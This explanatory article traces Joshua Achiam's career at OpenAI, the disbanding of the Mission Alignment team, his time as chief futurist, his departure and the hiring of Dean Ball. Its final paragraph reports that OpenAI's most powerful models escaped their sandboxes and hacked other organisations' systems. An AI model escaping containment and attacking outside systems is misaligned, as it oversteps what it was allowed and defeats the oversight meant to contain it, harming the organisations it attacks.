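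Agreeing on a specification is not enough, because developers must also get a model to follow it when it has a reason not to. Achiam also did not explain who would take part or what would happen if they could not agree. They might never agree about extinction, since someone who puts the risk at one in a million will want very different rules from someone who puts it at one in ten.

Achiam hoped society would respond to AI in a similar way as it had to the Industrial Revolution, which made cities filthy. People gradually identified the harm, discussed it and set new standards. But he also said that the agricultural revolution took millennia, the industrial one centuries, and computers and the internet decades. In his announcement that month, he wrote that AI was "poised to transform the world over just a few years". If so, a response as gradual as the earlier one would come far too late.

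Achiam's comparison of speeds is somewhat uneven. For the earlier revolutions he counted how long society took to change, while for AI he mostly described how much the models had improved, from near gibberish in 2015 to work on hard research problems in 2025. He admitted that social change was lagging behind the technology. His best evidence of rapid social change was that one person in ten regularly used ChatGPT, when three years earlier AI had hardly existed as a consumer product. But regular use can spread much faster than the reorganisation of work, which is what took so long in the past.

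### How did he expect people to cope?

Achiam doubted that markets would adjust quickly enough on their own. When a new method makes an old one obsolete, firms normally adapt or close and workers find other jobs, but that takes time. He wanted governments to expand social safety nets or create new ones, but did not specify what they should pay for.

He thought it was at least as important to give people wide access to AI and teach them to use it. His example was IBM, which has many experts in COBOL, an old programming language that banks still rely on. He said IBM's share price had fallen by about 10 percent because of talk that an AI product could write COBOL. Achiam thought IBM might eventually gain, because customers already trusted its experts, who could do more with the new tool.

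That may be true of IBM, but it is less reassuring for an individual programmer. If one expert with AI can do the work of five, four of the five may lose their jobs even if they all have access to it, unless lower prices bring in much more work. Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. In his own announcement, Achiam recalled that the web, for all its benefits, had let people download designs for 3D-printed guns. His employer also sold the access he was recommending, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want evidence beyond one company's share price.

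He defended access again in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable and the company withdrew it. Achiam wrote that he was most concerned that the dispute could make it normal for people to prove their citizenship electronically before using software. He pointed out that states had long wanted to build digital borders but had not yet fully done so. Shakeel Hashim quoted this warning in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* but was more hopeful. Hashim argued that the chaos might push governments to write clear rules, and cited talks between Anthropic and the White House on common tests for judging how seriously a model's safeguards have failed. Such tests would make sudden bans less likely, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a government from asking who is using a model.

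### Did he change his mind about AGI?

In the February talk, Achiam said AI was already "pretty close by most subjective measures" to what people would once have called AGI. He named three remaining gaps. Models still did worse than people at many less common tasks, could not work alone for long enough, and did not learn well enough from a few examples.

For the second gap, Achiam cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Achiam put this at roughly five to ten hours for the best models in February 2026 and said that it had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 54 to 108 hours in two years, or between one and three working weeks. A business still could not leave a model unsupervised on tasks it fails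 half the time, and Achiam acknowledged that people disagreed about whether the measure remained useful.

Achiam expected that "within a couple of years" people would look back and agree that AI had crossed the AGI threshold, perhaps without being able to say when. That is awkward for OpenAI, whose mission is about AGI, because it can't easily tie a promise to a moment it will recognize only afterwards.

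By the summer he had apparently gone further. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, an interview posted on August 4 (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he discussed why he believed society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. An unofficial summary, *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, adds that he worried about governments using AI to find and hoard secret software flaws, which could lead to surprise attacks and miscalculation in a crisis. He also speculated that physics limits how much computation fits into a given space and energy supply, so the best models might eventually become about equally capable. But he could not say how far away that limit was, and it would offer humans little protection if it were far above human ability.

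In November 2022, Achiam wrote that the "claimed timelines and probabilities" were "way, way out of connection to reality". Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that many people at OpenAI, including Altman, had since given timelines of that kind, and wondered what Achiam thought of that. Achiam's views have changed less than the quote suggests, because his main target was the belief that AGI would soon kill everyone. In the same thread, he called his own AGI timelines "short-ish", within two decades, and guessed that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2032. By 2026, however, he thought it had arrived or almost had. He did not mention the earlier forecast in his February talk or in the announcement of his new job, and no explanation of the change has surfaced.

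No new estimate of the risk has appeared. If Achiam thought in 2022 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2032, his one-in-a-million estimate implied that AGI, if it came by then, would have at most a two-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by that date. Its early arrival would therefore at most double his estimate. The estimate could then no longer depend on AGI being far off, only on his belief that such systems would have no reason, or no way, to kill everyone.

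## How and why did the team end, and what followed?

OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after about sixteen months. The public learned of it in February 2026, when Platformer reported that it had happened "in recent weeks" and that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. Achiam took the title of chief futurist on February 11. When he introduced himself in an OpenAI newsletter, he mentioned that he had most recently been head of mission alignment, but not that the team had ended.

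A spokesperson confirmed the news. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI said the members had moved to different roles and were doing similar work. Data Phoenix put the team at six or seven people, a difference that may only reflect whether Achiam is counted. OpenAI did not name the new roles, and it attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company. That may well be true, but it does not explain why OpenAI ended this team in particular.

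The spokesperson described the team as a support function. Its job was to explain OpenAI's purpose and the role of AI, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a translated account of TechCrunch's reporting. This description omits the attention to company culture that Altman had asked for in 2024, and OpenAI has not named anyone who does that now.

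### Why did some reports describe the loss of a safety team?

Some journalists took "alignment" in the team's name to mean technical work on AI models. Panda made this mistake the day after Achiam's announcement, and 吕倩 (2026) went further in July in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 吕倩 translated the team's name as "goal alignment", which sounds like the technical problem of giving a model the right goals, and changed OpenAI's "similar work" to similar *alignment* work. 吕倩 also reported that Achiam had lost a right to review new products before launch, and that safety staff had moved from an independent team into the business units.

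吕倩 gives no source for the right of review, which is as poorly supported as the veto that 徐 mentioned the next day.

The error leads people to worry about how OpenAI tests its models. There is no sign that Mission Alignment tested models, so its end probably made no difference to that testing. If OpenAI had broken up a team of technical reviewers, it might have released its next models with less testing, and outsiders could have looked for missing tests in the published results. The error also makes the criticism easy to dismiss, because OpenAI can truthfully answer that it lost no technical safety team without having to discuss who inside the company still asks whether it is keeping to its purpose.

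Data Phoenix called the Mission Alignment team's closure the second time in recent years that OpenAI had dissolved a mission-focused team, after Superalignment. That count leaves out the AGI Readiness team. Including it, OpenAI closed three such groups in less than two years. Only two of them, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, advised on the company's readiness or purpose, while Superalignment did technical research.

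### Did OpenAI drop the work or spread it around?

Critics say OpenAI repeatedly sets up groups to hold it to its purpose and then dissolves them. 吕倩 reported that some in the industry believed OpenAI's preparations to go public and its shift towards business customers were eroding its early commitment to safety and to being a nonprofit. 徐 wrote that some had seen the team's creation as a revival of the company's safety camp, but that it soon faded under commercial pressure.

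The history of the AGI Readiness team supports the critics. When OpenAI closed that team in October 2024, Brundage was handing some of its projects to Achiam, so for a while the company could say that another team had taken them on. It later closed Achiam's team too, and nobody has said publicly where the projects went. Each transfer may have been sensible, but unfinished work can easily be lost after two of them, especially when the people who started it have left.

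A team with a named head also gives employees someone to take concerns to. After a reorganisation, the former members may care about the mission as much as before, but it is no longer anyone's job to raise questions about the mission.

OpenAI says the work continues in other parts of the company, and there is a good case for that arrangement. A small group with no authority over products can only advise the people who make decisions, and it may hear about a decision too late, as perhaps happened with the subpoenas. Someone who works alongside those people can object earlier. A separate mission team may also encourage other employees to treat the mission as somebody else's job.

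Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was bringing such work closer to its researchers. 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), an article based on reporting by WIRED, says the company had spent the past year breaking down barriers between its research and policy staff. The researchers Boaz Barak, Noam Brown and Adrien Ecoffet all said they had become much more involved in policy. But a researcher can do a lot to help write rules for AI without ever asking whether their employer is living up to its promises.

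The evidence that would best test OpenAI's account against the critics' is not public. The most useful evidence would be what the former members did next. OpenAI's account would hold up well if most of them still spent their time on questions about the mission a year later, but the critics would look right if they had moved into ordinary product or communications work, or had left. An example of a decision the team changed would also help, as would knowing whether anyone has changed a similar one since. A memo giving the reason for the closure might settle the matter.

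That leaves the series of closures, which is also hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI closes other kinds of teams. It has also dropped commercial projects, including its Sora video app. If it dissolves most small teams within a couple of years, three closures are weak evidence of its attitude to the mission, but they are much stronger evidence if its other teams usually last.

### What did the chief futurist do?

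Achiam wrote that his goal in the new role was to support OpenAI's mission by "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He wanted to work out early what could go wrong, and to give the public, scientists and policymakers the information to deal with it. He also wanted to identify what could go right and speed it up.

This shifted his focus from the company to the outside world. In his announcement, he did not mention helping OpenAI's staff understand the mission or maintaining the company's culture. He named only one colleague, Jason Pruet, and Data Phoenix reported that it was unclear whether Achiam would lead a new team.

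He planned to work on two themes. The first was how AI might interact in unexpected ways with world events or with progress in other sciences. He compared this to the effects of the web and the technologies that followed it. For instance, cloud computing meant that one country's private data might be stored in another, and private firms gained access to satellite images once available only to militaries. The second was inference compute, which he expected to affect competition between companies, contests between nations, and where investors put their money.

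Achiam and Pruet promised to share "ideas, articles, and research", but set no schedule for doing so. They also promised to talk with experts through the OpenAI Forum, the company's series of public events. In his Forum talk on February 26, Achiam described the role as new and experimental, according to 智东西. In April he appeared at the Forum with Altman and Ecoffet to discuss much more capable AI, the same day the company released a policy blueprint on superintelligence.

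No essay by Achiam as chief futurist has surfaced since the international security paper, though he may have written some that drew little notice or stayed inside the company. 智东西 also reported that he had worked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other executives to promote government rules that fitted the company's mission. Such work would seldom appear under his name.

### Why did Achiam leave?

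Achiam announced on July 7, 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, less than five months after he became chief futurist. He told his colleagues on Slack, then posted the message on X. His last day was July 24.

智东西 published the whole message in Chinese. Achiam described leaving as graduating and wrote that there was no particular reason for it or its timing. He had been thinking about it for a while, and it now felt right. He wrote that the world already knew the secret, apparently meaning how powerful AI could become, so he could work for the mission outside a leading AI company. He recalled arriving as a 25-year-old intern, when computers could neither talk nor think. He was now 34, with a two-year-old son, and he wrote that computers were solving problems at the frontier of science.

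The message was otherwise very hopeful. Achiam believed people could reach a world where meeting everyone's basic needs was so easy that they would be offended anyone had once set the standard so low. But he wrote that everything depended on the choices people made together about AGI and superintelligence. He signed off with a dedication to safe AGI.

Several commentators took his departure as a protest, or at least as a symptom of wider problems at OpenAI. 吕倩 called it another typical case in an exodus of the company's safety camp and grouped him with Sutskever and Leike. But Leike publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety when he left, and Achiam made no such accusation. He had criticised the company in October 2025, when he thought doing so might end his career, so his silence in July is some evidence that he did not leave in protest.

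This is weak evidence, though, because people rarely list their complaints in a farewell to colleagues. Achiam also had a large financial stake in OpenAI, and on June 8 the company had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, so he had reasons to leave on good terms even if he was unhappy. His remark about working outside the company is also ambiguous. He may have thought the mission no longer needed him there, or found that he could do little for it in his job.

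Achiam did not name his next job. Achiam and Jaffee's interview, posted eleven days after he left, still introduced him as OpenAI's chief futurist, so they may have recorded it before his departure.

### Did Dean Ball's team replace him?

The day before Achiam's announcement, Dean Ball started work at OpenAI as head of a new team, Strategic Futures. As an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Ball had been a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the government and the AI industry.

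Ball announced his job on June 18, almost three weeks before Achiam's news. That timing weakens 徐's account of the two moves as one event in which a Washington insider displaced an idealist. Achiam may have told his managers much earlier that he was going, but nobody has reported that OpenAI hired Ball for that reason.

In *That Untravell'd World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Ball listed the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the effect of AI on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society. The team would work on proposals for legislation and on OpenAI's internal governance, together with the company's lawyers, technical staff and Preparedness team. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, summed this up as the politics of powerful AI rather than its engineering.

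Much of this overlaps with what Achiam had been doing, and "internal governance" is a more definite task than any in Altman's description of mission alignment. But Ball reports to Jason Kwon, the executive who defended the subpoenas that Achiam had criticised. Kwon said he expected to disagree with Ball at times and called that "a good thing". Ball's freedom to examine the company will depend partly on whether Kwon still welcomes disagreement when it concerns his own decisions.

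智东西 reported that OpenAI had not named a replacement for Achiam, and that nobody had explained publicly how it would divide his responsibilities. The same article said that Ball and Achiam would have a short handover, which suggests that Ball was his successor, but the Chinese word may only be a translation of "overlap", since both men worked at OpenAI from July 6 to July 24.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), published when the team launched its blog in August, does not mention Achiam, the Mission Alignment team or the post of chief futurist. Ball explained that the team had changed the name to avoid confusion with a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, although the blog's title also resembles Achiam's language, as he often spoke of an "Intelligence Age".

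Ball's main concern is that AI will concentrate power. He argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, because soldiers and police had to follow orders and workers had to pay taxes. If machines could do the fighting and administration, and data centres could supply the revenue, a government might no longer need its people's consent. People could then lose their influence even if they kept the right to vote. Ball wants a balance in which no government, company or small group can dominate the rest. He does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because someone malicious could then harm millions of people.

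That principle could be used to criticise OpenAI, and Ball writes that no one company should control the economy. But he was writing about how society should change, and the post carries a notice that it gives only his own views. He does not say that the team will judge whether OpenAI is serving its mission.

### Who else left that summer?

Several people with more direct responsibility for safety or ethics left around the same time. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) grouped Achiam with them, in wording that could suggest he left in August.

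Senior people on the business side were leaving too. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down in July, and the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer announced their departures in August. Fortune (2026) also listed three executives who had announced in April that they were leaving, and Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales. Zoph had returned to OpenAI early in the year and left again in June. With so many departures across the company, it is hard to show that OpenAI was pushing out its safety staff in particular.

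An unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. This is poor evidence about Achiam, because the source did not name anyone and the article is mostly about executives on the business side.

Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. It came just as those models were found to have escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems. That reorganisation was a far stronger reason for concern about OpenAI's technical safety work than the end of Mission Alignment.
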